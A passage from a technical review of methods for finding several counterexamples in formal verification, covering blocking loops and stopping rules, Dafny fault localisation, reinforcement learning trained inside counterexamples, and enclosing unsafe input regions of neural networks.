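$$|C| \le (1+g)\,m_C \le (1+g)\,m_D \le (1+g)\,|D|,$$

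where $m_C$ and $m_D$ are the optimal sizes in the two runs. With a tolerance of 10%, a counterexample with 22 pairs guarantees that no later one has fewer than 20.

Tolerance doesn't help with the final run of a complete search, because that run has to prove that no solution exists, and no nearly correct answer can replace that proof.

### When to stop

The right moment to stop depends on what the engineer wants to claim about the list.

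| The loop stops when | The engineer can then claim |
|---|---|
| it reaches a fixed number of results or a time limit | The model has at least these counterexamples. |
| the solver proves that no remaining counterexample has k or fewer elements | Every minimal counterexample with up to k elements is on the list. |
| the solver proves that no remaining counterexample contains a new element | Every harmful element occurs somewhere on the list. |
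| the solver proves that no counterexample remains | Every minimal counterexample is on the list. |

Ji and Filieri use a fixed budget, which is easy to plan for. If every run was optimal, no minimal counterexample missing from the list is smaller than the last one on it. Otherwise, the list gives no information about the missing failures.

To apply a size limit, one adds the constraint $\sum_i x_i \le k$ and runs the loop until the solver reports that there is no solution. A run that stops early is also enough if its lower bound is above k. A small k limits how long the list can get. With 40 elements and k = 3, there can be at most 9,880 minimal counterexamples. But the smallest counterexamples aren't necessarily the most dangerous. In the small MDP, a limit of two pairs excludes {b, e, f}, which reaches the unsafe state with the same probability as {a}.

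Stopping as soon as a new counterexample contains only familiar elements can end the search far too early. In the chain with 20 stages, suppose the first counterexample takes the first action everywhere, the next switches to the second action only in stage 1, and the third switches only in stage 2. The fourth may switch in both stages, which adds no new pair, so the loop would stop with 22 of the 40 harmful pairs found.

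A reliable version of this rule demands a new element. If U contains all the elements seen so far, the extra constraint is

$$\sum_{i \notin U} x_i \ge 1.$$

If the solver reports that no solution exists under both this constraint and superset blocking, the list covers every harmful element. A minimal counterexample with an element outside U couldn't contain any earlier result, so neither constraint would exclude it. In the chain, a solver that minimises size may add only one new pair per run and need up to 21 runs to complete the cover. If it maximises the number of new pairs, it completes the cover in the second run.

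A useless element can satisfy the constraint. Suppose stage 2 had a third action that led back to stage 1. No minimal counterexample contains this action, but the solver could add it to any counterexample it hasn't returned yet. If the engineer keeps the padded set, the action joins U and appears on the list as if it were harmful. If the engineer removes the padding first, the action stays outside U. After covering all 40 harmful pairs, the loop could go through the rest of the million counterexamples, because the solver can add the same action to a different one each time. The redundant constraints for MDPs prevent such padding by allowing only pairs that the policy chooses, and a policy that chose the action leading back could never get past stage 2.

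To cover kinds of failure instead of elements, the engineer needs to describe each kind in a form the solver can block, as in the method of Vick and colleagues. The loop then stops when every violation belongs to a known kind.

Proving that no counterexamples remain allows the strongest claim but is often infeasible. Liffiton and colleagues tested several methods on 300 contradictory formulas from a solver competition, with an hour for each formula. No method found every minimal contradictory set for more than 30 formulas. The best version of MARCO still found at least two such sets for 235 formulas and more than 100 for 137. The formulas had up to 16 million constraints and no probabilities, so these success rates don't carry over to small MDPs.

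## Do several counterexamples help debugging or training more than one?

In the small MDP, an engineer who has seen {a}, {b, d} and {b, e, f} can choose a better repair than one who has seen only {a}. Only experiments can show whether several counterexamples also help in real debugging or in training a learning agent, and a fair experiment would vary only the number of counterexamples. Few published experiments do that, and most compare a method that uses counterexamples with one that uses none.

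### Blocking paths in Dafny programs

The most detailed comparison concerns Dafny, a programming language in which programmers state what each method requires and guarantees, and a verifier checks the code against these conditions. When a check fails, Dafny reports the violated condition and can show one path through the code that violates it. *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) tested whether additional paths make the faulty line easier to find.

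Their program blocks paths by editing the code. It finds the last branch the failing path takes, inserts `assume false` there and runs the verifier again. The verifier then ignores every run that enters that branch, so any new counterexample must avoid it. The program repeats this until the verifier finds no further counterexample for that condition.

Their example is a method that should return its input x whenever x is positive. One branch handles x > 1 and wrongly returns x + 1. The next handles x = 1 and wrongly returns x + 2. The verifier first returns the path for x = 1. With that branch blocked, it returns the path for x = 2, and with both blocked, it finds no more counterexamples.

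Blocking a branch can remove more than one path at a time. Suppose a method contains two if-statements in a row and the error is inside the second. A run can enter or skip the first one on its way to the error, so there are two failing paths, but blocking the second branch removes both. The loop therefore ends once every failing path enters a blocked branch, much like the loop of Ji and Filieri, which sets selectors to zero. This can happen before the loop has captured all unique failing paths, although Silva and colleagues write that it ends only after capturing them all.

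For the experiment, Silva and colleagues took programs from DafnyBench, a collection of mostly textbook-style Dafny programs, and used a tool to make small changes to the code, such as swapping two variables or deleting a statement. This gave 57,925 programs that compiled but failed verification. They drew 500 of these at random, averaging 88 lines. Each has one artificial fault at a known place.

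They compared three ways of turning counterexamples into a list of suspicious lines:

- *One raw path* lists the lines on the path that Dafny returns.
- *One ranked path* adds the conditions of the if-statements and loops around those lines. It puts the most deeply nested lines first, and conditions before other lines at the same depth.
- *Several ranked paths* collects paths by blocking and treats them in the same way, but puts the lines that occur on the most paths first.

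Their main measure is the EXAM score, r/(N − 1), where N is the number of candidate lines and r is the number of harmless lines a developer reads before the faulty one. A score of 0 means the faulty line comes first. If the list doesn't contain the faulty line, they compute the score as if the developer read the remaining lines in random order.

| Method | EXAM score, whole file | Fault ranked first | Fault in top five | Fault on the list |
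|---|---|---|---|---|
| One raw path | 0.243 | 12% | 50% | 61.4% |
| One ranked path | 0.127 | 27% | 76% | 80.8% |
| Several ranked paths | 0.109 | 43% | 78% | 84.0% |

### Better ranking or more paths?

The EXAM score falls by 0.134 from the top row to the bottom row. Better treatment of a single path accounts for 0.116 of that improvement, or about 87%, and the additional paths account for the remaining 0.018.

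The share of faults ranked first, however, rises by 15 percentage points with better treatment of one path and by another 16 with more paths. Chance can't explain the second increase. Of the 111 programs where only one of the two ranking methods put the faulty line first, the method with several paths did so in 96. But the share of faults in the top five rises by only two points, so the extra paths mainly improve the order at the top of the list. A developer who already reads the first five lines gains little from the extra paths.

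Silva and colleagues also tested the multi-path method with parts switched off. Without counting how many paths contain each line, it ranked the fault first in 36% of programs. So about nine points of the 16-point gain came from including lines from more paths, and seven from counting. Without the surrounding conditions, the method ranked the fault first in only 18% of programs and had an EXAM score of 0.190, which was worse than using a single path with those conditions.

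One raw path did worse than checking the failing method's lines in random order, which had an EXAM score of 0.187. This is probably because the raw path often omits the faulty line, and the score is then calculated as if the developer searched the rest of the file. When the search covered only the failing method, the raw path did better than random order, with a score of 0.322 compared with 0.483.

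The experiment suits the multi-path method because each program has a single fault. The failing paths of a condition therefore usually have a common cause, and a line that occurs on all of them is a good suspect. With two unrelated faults, as in the example with x + 1 and x + 2, the lines that both paths share may contain neither fault. The faults are also artificial, and no developers took part, so the scores describe a person who patiently reads the list from top to bottom. The experiment also does not show how many paths are enough, since it only compares one path with all the paths the loop found.

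For comparison, Silva and colleagues gave the code alone to an open-weight language model, qwen3-coder-next. It ranked the faulty line first in 58% of programs, more often than the multi-path method did, but its list included that line at any rank in only 72.6%. When they added the verifier's error message, the model ranked the faulty line first in 37% of programs. Adding the multi-path ranking as well raised this to 46%. The extra paths may have offset some of the harm from the error message, but the model ranked the faulty line first most often with the code alone. Silva and colleagues didn't compare giving the model one path with giving it several.

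### Several counterexamples for a failed proof

Proof repair can also use several counterexamples at once. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, often needs the programmer to supply loop invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every pass through a loop. *ExVerus* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes these invariants and repairs them when a proof fails.

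A counterexample here is a program state σ that satisfies the assumptions A of a failed proof step and violates its conclusion C:

$$\sigma \models A \wedge \neg C.$$

Verus itself rarely produces a readable counterexample. In one case its solver returned "unknown" for a 7,083-line query, with a log of 3,130 lines. ExVerus therefore has the language model write a much smaller query about the original program variables. For a function that finds the largest number in an array, the resulting state has an array of two entries, both −1, and a recorded maximum of 0. If the failure concerns an invariant, ExVerus puts the values into a copy of the loop body and uses Verus to check that the failure occurs.

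The language model then judges whether an actual run could reach these states. If it could, the annotation is wrong and must be replaced. If it couldn't, the annotation is too weak and must be strengthened to exclude them. The repaired proof has to block every state in the set. Blocking is the purpose of the repair, whereas the enumeration loop blocks a counterexample only to find the next one.

In ExVerus, Yang and colleagues generate several counterexamples for each error to help the language model identify what the failures have in common. They report that ExVerus solves 38% more tasks on average than the best earlier system. But the earlier system doesn't use counterexamples, so this comparison doesn't show whether several are better than one.

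Several states that violate the same invariant may also be instances of a single failure. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) avoids this repetition by grouping counterexamples. Language models try to infer a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, from examples. After each wrong guess, a program returns strings that the guess wrongly matches or wrongly excludes. The program can merge characters that have the same effect, so the single counterexample S[0-9]#run stands for ten strings. Liu and colleagues count these clusters among the strategies that make the learning effective. The task does not involve safety, but the same idea could apply to safety violations, where a few counterexamples that each cover many cases may be more useful than a long list of similar ones.

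### Training inside counterexamples

The idea of training on several counterexamples goes back to a 2023 experiment by Ji and Filieri, who generated the counterexamples from a model of the agent's recorded runs. Their agent alternates between training online in its real environment and training offline inside the counterexamples.

In the online phase it learns by Q-learning. After taking action a in state s, receiving the reward R(s, a) and arriving in s′, it updates its estimate to

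$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. In environments with continuous states, DQN replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network.

Meanwhile, a statistical test monitors how often episodes end in an unsafe state. After each episode, it updates a probability distribution for the true violation rate and computes the odds that this rate exceeds λ. The online phase stops once the test has at least 50 samples and the odds are above a limit, which was 1 in the main experiments. If the initial distribution treats all rates as equally likely and λ is 0.2, ten unsafe episodes among the first 50 are enough to stop the phase.

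The offline phase then works as follows:

1. The program updates the model with the new runs and generates counterexamples, up to a maximum number.
2. Inside each counterexample, it simulates 50 episodes, or 100 in one of the environments. The counterexample prescribes one action in each of its states, so the agent doesn't choose.
3. For each step, the program draws the next abstract state at random according to the model's probabilities. It then looks for a recorded transition between the two abstract states and lets the agent learn from it as if it had just happened. If there is no such transition, it discards the episode.
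4. When an episode reaches an unsafe state, the agent receives a penalty. This lowers the Q-value of the last action and, through the update rule, those of the actions that led there.

Afterwards the agent returns to its real environment and the test restarts. The offline phase makes an action less attractive but never forbids it. Ji and Filieri argue that learning therefore still converges to a maximum-reward policy that meets the safety requirement, if one exists. If every maximum-reward policy is unsafe, the Q-values may oscillate, because the online phases keep raising the values that the offline phases lower.

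The small MDP shows why several counterexamples could help. If the agent trains only inside {a}, it learns to avoid a. Suppose it then expects more reward from b than from c. It takes b and d and reaches the unsafe state half the time, until the test stops it and it can train inside {b, d}. If it had trained inside all three counterexamples at once, it might have settled on c without those failures. Training on all three could also have a drawback, because b occurs in two of them and the agent therefore receives more penalties for it. If a safe and useful route also began with b, the agent might abandon that route too.

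### The published gain, recalculated

Ji and Filieri tested the method in four environments in which an agent moves up, down, left or right:

- In DiscreteGrid, it must visit two goals in order, and 15% of its moves go in a random direction.
- FrozenLake8x8 is a grid of slippery ice with holes, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time.
- HybridGrid has the same layout as DiscreteGrid but continuous positions and moves of random length.
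- MarsRover uses the terrain of a canyon on Mars, and its unsafe regions don't fit exactly into boxes.

In the first two, they compared the agent with ordinary Q-learning and with LCRL, an existing method that changes the rewards during training to encourage safe behaviour. They compared it with DQN in the others. The agents started with no knowledge of the environment. The safety rates come from ten runs, and the last two columns are calculated from those rates.

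| Environment | Rate implied by λ | Ordinary learning | LCRL | With counterexamples | Rise in safety rate | Fall in unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 0.80 | 0.299 | 0.387 | 0.572 | 91% | 39% |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 0.65 | 0.339 | 0.401 | 0.443 | 31% | 16% |
| HybridGrid | 0.80 | 0.548 | not applicable | 0.687 | 25% | 31% |
| MarsRover | 0.80 | 0.681 | not applicable | 0.775 | 14% | 29% |

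The main result is an average gain of 40.3% over ordinary learning. This is the mean of four relative increases in the safety rate, and DiscreteGrid contributes more than half of it. Without DiscreteGrid, the mean is about 23%. The 29.1% gain over LCRL is also the mean of two very different gains, 48% in DiscreteGrid and 10% in FrozenLake8x8.

The abstract also wrongly describes the 40.3% as a reduction in safety violations. In DiscreteGrid, the safety rate rises from 0.299 to 0.572, so the unsafe rate falls from 0.701 to 0.428, or by 39%. Averaged over the four environments, the unsafe rate falls by about 29%, which is still a substantial improvement.

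None of the safety rates reached the target. A threshold of λ = 0.2 requires at least 80% of episodes to be safe, but the method achieved 57% in DiscreteGrid and 69% in HybridGrid. MarsRover came closest, 2.5 percentage points below its target. These accumulated rates include failures from early in training, so they don't show that the final policies were unsafe. In DiscreteGrid, the agent needed no more offline phases after the first 1,000 episodes. Ji and Filieri attribute its fast progress to the grid layout, which boxes can represent accurately.

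The extra safety did not reduce the reward much in most cases. The final reward was higher than with ordinary learning in three environments but fell from 0.947 to 0.86 in MarsRover.

### What the gain owes to the number of counterexamples

Ji and Filieri trained the agent inside an average of 6 to 21 counterexamples per offline phase, and deliberately made them different from one another. But they didn't run the method with a single counterexample per phase, or with several similar ones.

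In their appendix, they varied other settings. In FrozenLake8x8, they changed the penalty from −0.1 to −1 and the number of simulated episodes per counterexample from 20 to 100, and the safety rate stayed between 40.4% and 45.8%. Raising the limit on the odds from 1 to 10, which makes offline phases rarer, gave rates between 36.8% and 39.6%. They also varied how finely the program divides the states into boxes and how readily it merges them. None of these tests changed the number of counterexamples or how much they differ, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain is due to diversity.

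It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from counterexamples at all. Compared with ordinary learning, the agent gets extra practice on recorded transitions and extra penalties for unsafe states. An agent that replayed its recorded failures in random order would get both without verification, but the experiment did not include one. A cleaner test would fix the total number of simulated episodes and compare drawing them from random failures, one counterexample, several similar counterexamples, or several different ones.

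DiscreteGrid had the fewest counterexamples per phase and the largest relative gain, while MarsRover had the most counterexamples and the smallest gain. But the environments also differ in size, randomness and learning algorithm, so comparing them doesn't show whether the number of counterexamples affected the gain.

An older method shows how the benefit of another counterexample can depend on what is already in the set. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, consider an agent that imitates an expert without knowing the reward. They describe each policy by a vector μ, which summarises the kinds of states it visits. Whenever the agent learns an unsafe policy, a model checker adds one counterexample to a growing set. The learner then looks for a weight vector ω that maximises

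$$\min_{\pi,\tilde\pi,c}\; \omega^{T}\big(k(\mu_E - \mu_\pi) + (1-k)(\mu_{\tilde\pi} - \mu_c)\big).$$

Here E is the expert, π and π̃ are safe policies found so far, c is a counterexample, and k balances imitation against safety. Because of the minimum, the value depends only on the counterexample that is hardest to separate from the safe policies. Adding a new counterexample can change the result considerably if it differs from the earlier ones, but hardly changes it if it is a near-copy.

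In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, imitation alone gave a policy that was unsafe with probability 49.1% and kept the pole up for 165 steps on average. With a limit of 10% on that probability, the new method reached 7.2% and 136 steps. With a limit of 5%, it reached 0.04%, but the average dropped to 83 steps. The returned policies always meet the limit, because the model checker rejects those that don't and the agent starts with a safe policy it can fall back on. This guarantee doesn't depend on how many counterexamples the set contains, and Zhou and Li didn't compare the growing set with using only the latest counterexample.

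### Practising from every region the verifier finds

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method with a better control group. It starts with a trained policy in the form of a decision tree, which divides the states into boxes and assigns an action to each. The environment has no random transitions, so the requirement is a logical one. A verifier computes the set of states that the policy can reach from all permitted starting points after one step, two steps and so on. When some of these sets become unsafe, the program traces each one back to an earlier region from which the policy goes wrong.

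These regions become starting points for further training. Unlike in the method of Ji and Filieri, the agent chooses its own actions there, so it can practise a way out. If $D_0$ is the usual distribution of starting states and B the set of extracted regions, the new distribution is

$$D = (1-p)\,D_0 + \frac{p}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} U(b),$$

where U(b) picks a state uniformly from region b. With p = 0.5, half of the practice episodes begin in a counterexample region. The verifier then checks the new policy, and the loop continues.

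The control, called Uninformed, runs the same loop with p = 0. It still uses the verifier to decide whether to keep each new policy, so the two versions differ only in where practice begins. König and colleagues ran both in two environments.

In CartPole, another version of the pole-balancing task, the verifier could initially prove 63.8 steps safe on average. After two rounds, this rose to at least 85.1 with counterexamples and 74.5 without. After the last round, it was at least 92.7 with counterexamples and 85.2 without. These averages are lower bounds because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs with counterexamples and 26 of 48 without. No policy was proven safe for the full 200 steps.

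The additional safe steps came with a lower average return. Out of a possible 500, it fell from 496 to 423 with counterexamples and to 477 without them. König and colleagues suggest the return fell because practice episodes end at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. But practice also ends at step 200 in the control group, so this can't explain the difference between the groups.

In MountainCarContinuous, a car has to gain enough momentum to climb out of a valley within 200 steps. The loop produced a policy proven to succeed from every starting position in 53 of 60 runs with counterexamples and 46 of 60 without. Both versions succeeded in 42 matched pairs, only the version with counterexamples in 11, and only the version without them in 4. If the pairs were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. They aren't fully independent, because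 the 60 runs start from only six distinct policies, so the evidence is even weaker than that. Counterexamples did speed up the process a little, from an average of 2.7 rounds to 2.2 when both versions succeeded.

The experiments also show why training from random starts can miss a failure. For one CartPole policy with a nearly perfect return, only 12 of 100 million random starts led to a violation within 200 steps. A verifier can find such cases for training, even if they are too rare for the agent to encounter by itself.

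Both versions of the loop use either every extracted region or none, so the comparison measures how much counterexamples help, but not whether several help more than one. The number of regions also depends on the decision tree, not just on the failures. If the tree's boundaries cut one failure into 100 regions and leave another whole, the first gets 100 times as much practice, because the program picks every region with equal probability, whatever its size. Grouping regions by failure before drawing from them would correct this, but the program would first need a way to recognise which regions belong to the same failure.

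## What can be blocked when inputs are continuous or the system can only be tested?

Selectors take only the values 0 and 1, so each excluded set brings the blocking loop closer to its end. Many systems take real numbers as inputs, and excluding a single failing input then rules out almost none of the failing inputs. Suppose a neural network's output must not fall below 0 but is −0.4 at some input. If the output changes by at most 10 times the change in the input, every input less than 0.04 away also fails, so the solver can return one of those next.

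ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, has failures of this kind. It consists of 45 neural networks, each with five inputs that describe the position, heading and speed of another aircraft relative to one's own. One requirement is that a network must never rank "clear of conflict" last among its possible advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) plots where one of the networks violates this requirement. The failing positions of the other aircraft fill an area of the plot, so there are infinitely many.

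### Blocking a box around each failure

The obvious remedy is to block the surroundings of each failing input x* as well. The next input must then differ from x* by at least δ in at least one coordinate, either upwards or downwards. A MILP can express this with two 0/1 variables per coordinate, $u_i$ for "above" and $l_i$ for "below":

$$x_i \ge x^*_i + \delta - M(1-u_i), \qquad x_i \le x^*_i - \delta + M(1-l_i), \qquad \sum_i (u_i + l_i) \ge 1.$$

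If $u_i = 1$, the new input must be at least δ above x* in coordinate i. If $u_i = 0$, the large constant M makes the condition hold automatically, and M = 1 + δ is large enough for inputs between 0 and 1. The last constraint requires at least one of the conditions to apply, so the solver can't return any input inside a box of radius δ around x*.

When the solver reports that no solution remains, every failing input lies within δ of a listed one in every coordinate. This guarantee is weaker than that of superset blocking, because a box can also block an unrelated failure. A smaller δ reduces this risk but requires more boxes.

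With five inputs and δ = 0.1, each box has sides of 0.2 and a volume of $0.2^5 = 0.00032$. Covering the unit cube therefore takes at least 1/0.00032 = 3,125 boxes. Halving the sides raises this minimum to 100,000.

The loop may need many more boxes than the minimum, because the boxes can overlap. The solver only has to keep each new centre at least 0.1 away from each earlier one in at least one coordinate. If every input fails, the solver could return all $11^5 = 161{,}051$ points whose coordinates are multiples of 0.1.

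Each box also makes the MILP harder to solve. In five dimensions, a box adds 10 binary variables and 11 constraints, so 3,125 boxes add 31,250 binary variables. A box excludes nothing in the relaxed problem, because setting $u_1 = l_1 = \tfrac12$ satisfies the last constraint and still permits x*. The solver therefore has to branch before the box excludes any points.

### Blocking patterns of failure over time

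A designer may care less about the exact input than about when the system fails and how often. There are only finitely many such patterns over a limited number of steps, so a complete list is possible even if infinitely many runs fail. Goyal, Bergman and Duggirala (2023), in *BDD for Complete Characterization of a Safety Violation in Linear Systems*, compute this list for systems of the form

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t,$$

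where x is the state, u is an input within fixed limits, and A and B are matrices.

Their small example is an oscillating particle with three state variables, one of which must stay below 0.4 for 15 steps. The set of reachable states overlaps the unsafe region at steps 3, 4, 5, 12 and 13. Each run therefore has a pattern of five digits, one for each of these steps, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The pattern 11000 means the run is unsafe only at steps 3 and 4.

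The state at each step is a linear function of the starting state and the inputs so far, so "unsafe at step 3" and "safe at step 3" are both linear conditions on the starting state and the inputs. A linear program can check whether any run satisfies a given combination of these conditions.

The algorithm stores the combinations in a binary decision diagram, a graph that branches on one digit at a time. It first splits on step 3, where one branch requires the run to be unsafe and the other requires it to be safe. It then splits each branch on step 4 and each later step in turn, and cuts off any branch that no run satisfies. For example, no run is unsafe at step 3 but safe at step 4, so one check removes all eight patterns that begin with 10.

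Ten of the 32 patterns are possible. One of them, 00000, is a safe run, and the other nine are violations. Every run that is unsafe at step 12 or 13 is also unsafe at steps 4 and 5, which a designer couldn't learn from a single counterexample. A designer can also use the diagram to check other requirements. For example, four of the patterns violate the rule that a run which is unsafe in the first five steps must be safe from then on.

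A blocking loop could produce the same list by using a 0/1 variable for each of the five steps, connected to the safety condition through the constant M. The loop would block each pattern of these variables in the exact form and leave the other variables out of the blocking constraint, as in projection.

The diagram saves work when few patterns are possible. One of the larger test systems had four state variables and 19 steps at which it could be unsafe. Nineteen steps can form 524,288 patterns, but only 37 were possible in this system, and the diagram had 294 nodes. Building it took 1,910 seconds, while computing the reachable states took 5 seconds. In the worst case, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of potentially unsafe steps.

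Goyal and colleagues shrink the diagram by merging nodes that have the same possible continuations. This cut the 294 nodes to 99 but took 5,861 seconds, because comparing nodes requires solving a MILP. The proof that the list is complete applies only to the diagram without merging. Rounding errors in the MILP can cause nodes with different continuations to be merged, which may remove possible patterns or add impossible ones. Goyal and colleagues write that they observed no numerical instability, but the caption of their results table says that some results are incomplete because of it.

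The method also requires the unsafe region to be defined by a single linear inequality. With several inequalities, "safe" would mean that at least one of them fails, and a linear program can't express that either-or condition.

### Counting the unsafe inputs of a neural network

A MILP can also encode many neural networks. The most common type uses the ReLU function, which turns a neuron's value z into y = max(0, z). One binary variable a per neuron is enough:

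$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le z + M(1-a), \qquad y \le M a.$$

Once the solver has fixed every a, the network is a linear function. If the requirement is also linear, the failing inputs that share these values form a polytope, a region with flat sides. If the loop blocked the combination of a's after each result, it would eventually list every unsafe polytope. But a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons can have up to $2^{64}$ combinations, and neighbouring polytopes often belong to the same failure.

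In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) divide the input space instead. They ask a verifier whether each part contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, they cut it in half and repeat the check on each half. Otherwise, the part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The parts don't overlap, so the method needs no blocking constraints. In a toy example with two inputs rounded to two decimals, it finds that 8,951 of 10,201 inputs are unsafe.

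Marzari and colleagues prove that this counting problem is #P-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for counting. The exact method took between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs and the same hidden layers, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

They therefore also estimate the unsafe share. Their program, CountingProVe, finds some unsafe inputs by sampling and splits the space so that about half of them lie on each side. It keeps one side at random and repeats this until an exact count is feasible. After s splits, the estimate is

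$$2^{\,s-\beta} \cdot v \cdot r,$$

where v is the share of the volume that remains and r the unsafe share within it. Each unsafe input survives the random choices with probability $2^{-s}$, so the factor $2^s$ makes up for the discarded inputs on average. The small number β lowers the estimate slightly. The probability that one run gives too high a value is then less than $2^{-\beta}$, and the smallest value from t runs is too high with probability less than $2^{-\beta t}$. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit on the unsafe share.

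In the experiments, β was 0.02 and t was 350, so each limit has a less than 0.8% chance of being wrong. Both limits hold with a probability of at least 98.4%, slightly less than the 99% that Marzari and colleagues state for the interval. For one ACAS Xu network, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, the estimate took four hours, and the estimated unsafe share for the "clear of conflict" requirement was between 2.35% and 5.22%. If we scale the inputs to a unit cube, blocking even 2.35% of it would take at least 74 boxes with sides of 0.2.

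If the unsafe share is a few per cent, plain random sampling can estimate it with much less computation. About 12,000 random inputs give an interval three percentage points wide with 99% confidence, and the network can process them almost instantly. The share also doesn't show where the failures are or whether they form one region or many.

### Enclosing the unsafe regions

The set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs is its preimage, so the unsafe inputs are the preimage of the unsafe outputs. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, describe how to enclose a preimage from inside and outside. If g(x) is a score that is at least 0 exactly when the output is unsafe, their program computes linear functions that satisfy

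$$\underline{a}^T x + \underline{b} \;\le\; g(x) \;\le\; \overline{a}^T x + \overline{b}.$$

An input is unsafe if the lower function is at least 0 there, and safe if the upper function is negative there. The program then divides the space and computes tighter functions for each part. The outer enclosure provides a form of completeness, since no failure can lie outside it. However, it can also contain safe inputs, and it doesn't separate the failures into kinds.

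Dividing the space by input values works poorly for networks with many inputs, such as those that process images. Björklund and colleagues therefore divide it by whether a chosen neuron's value is negative. They report that their program is at least ten times as fast as its predecessor, PREMAP, on control tasks. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) presents a method that removes provably safe inputs round by round, and the network is safe if none remain.

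Another approach gives up proof in exchange for speed. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, present RF-ProVe, which needs only the network's outputs. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains decision trees to tell which of them belong to the preimage. Each leaf of a tree is a box, and the program considers the boxes in which every sampled input belonged. It tests a box with

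$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}$$

inputs, where δ is now the permitted probability of error and R the required share of the box that belongs to the preimage. For δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, n is 1,379. If less than 99.5% of the box belonged to the preimage, the probability that all 1,379 inputs did would be below 0.1%, so a box that passes is very probably almost pure.

For a control task called DubinsRejoin, the programs had to describe the region of inputs for which a network ranks a particular pair of actions highest, and the target was to cover 90% of it. These inputs aren't necessarily unsafe, but the method would be the same if they were.

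| Program | Purity of the boxes | Boxes | Share covered | Wrongly included | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | proven | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | statistical | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | statistical | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The coverage figures are estimates from samples. RF-ProVe has a theorem guaranteeing a certain level of coverage, but the experiments don't come close to meeting its conditions. At the resolution Marzari and colleagues used, a network with four inputs would need more than 1.4 billion training samples to meet them. Even a reliable figure of 90% would refer only to volume, so the missing 10% could be the edges of known regions or a small separate region with a different cause.

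### Training on regions instead of points

An incomplete list of regions can still be useful for training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) trains a network V that assigns a number to each state of a system. A value of 0 or less should certify that a given controller will keep the system safe from that state onwards. This requires every state x with V(x) ≤ 0 to be safe and to lead to a next state where V is also 0 or less. A counterexample is a state that breaks either condition.

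An existing method searches for counterexamples one at a time by following the network's gradient, the direction in which the violation increases fastest. Clement and colleagues instead use decision trees to find boxes of violating states and draw many counterexamples from each box. A box can include some non-violating states without causing problems, because the program checks each state before training on it. When the search finds nothing new for a while, a MILP solver either proves the certificate correct or returns a counterexample that the search missed.

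The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The table gives the average share of truly safe states that the finished network certified and the average total time.

| Task | State variables | Certified, gradient search | Certified, regions | Time, gradient search | Time, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
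| Cart Pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| RoboRacer | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 150 min | 1,729 s |
| Robot Arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

Training with regions was faster on every task, but each average covers only three random seeds. For Unicycle and Robot Arm, the gradient method's training time has a standard deviation larger than its mean, so the size of the speed-up is very uncertain. On Cart Pole, the certified share was slightly lower with regions. Clement and colleagues attribute this to the curved borders of the violating regions, which axis-aligned boxes fit badly.

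Clement and colleagues also ran a control that drew states at random from the whole space and kept those that violated a condition. It differed from training with regions only in where the counterexamples came from. On Pendulum, the control needed 1,934 training iterations on average, compared with 1,563 for regions. On Robot Arm, the control produced no verified certificate within 5,000 iterations, while training with regions needed 2,129. The source of the counterexamples therefore seems to matter more on the harder task. With two layers of 64 neurons, which they tried only on Pendulum, training with regions still needed about half as many iterations as gradient search.

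### Penalising similarity when the system can only be run

A driving simulator or a language model behind a web interface may be too large to encode, or its inner workings may be secret. The tester can still run the system and give each run a score f(x) that is negative if the run violates the requirement. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues build such a score from the requirement and minimise it with a general-purpose optimiser. For the "clear of conflict" requirement, the score is the highest of the other four outputs minus the output for "clear of conflict".

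An optimiser of this kind will tend to return to the worst failure it knows. The tester could discard every candidate that lies too close to an earlier failure, which takes no solver at all. But if most candidates are too close, the optimiser gets no information about where to look instead. A penalty that shrinks with distance provides a direction:

$$\text{minimise}\quad f(x) + \beta \,\max_j\, \max\!\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{d(x, x_j)}{r}\Big).$$

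Here the $x_j$ are the failures found so far, d is a distance, r is the distance at which the penalty ends, and β is now the size of the penalty.

The choice of β and r determines what the search finds. Take a single input between 0 and 1 and the score

$$f(x) = \min\big(0.1,\; -1 + 5|x-0.3|,\; -0.2 + 5|x-0.8|\big).$$

The system fails badly around 0.3 and mildly around 0.8, and all other inputs are safe. The first search returns 0.3. With r = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the penalised score at 0.3 is −0.5, which is still lower than the −0.2 at 0.8, so the search returns the same failure. With β = 0.9, the score at 0.3 rises to −0.1, so the search returns 0.8.

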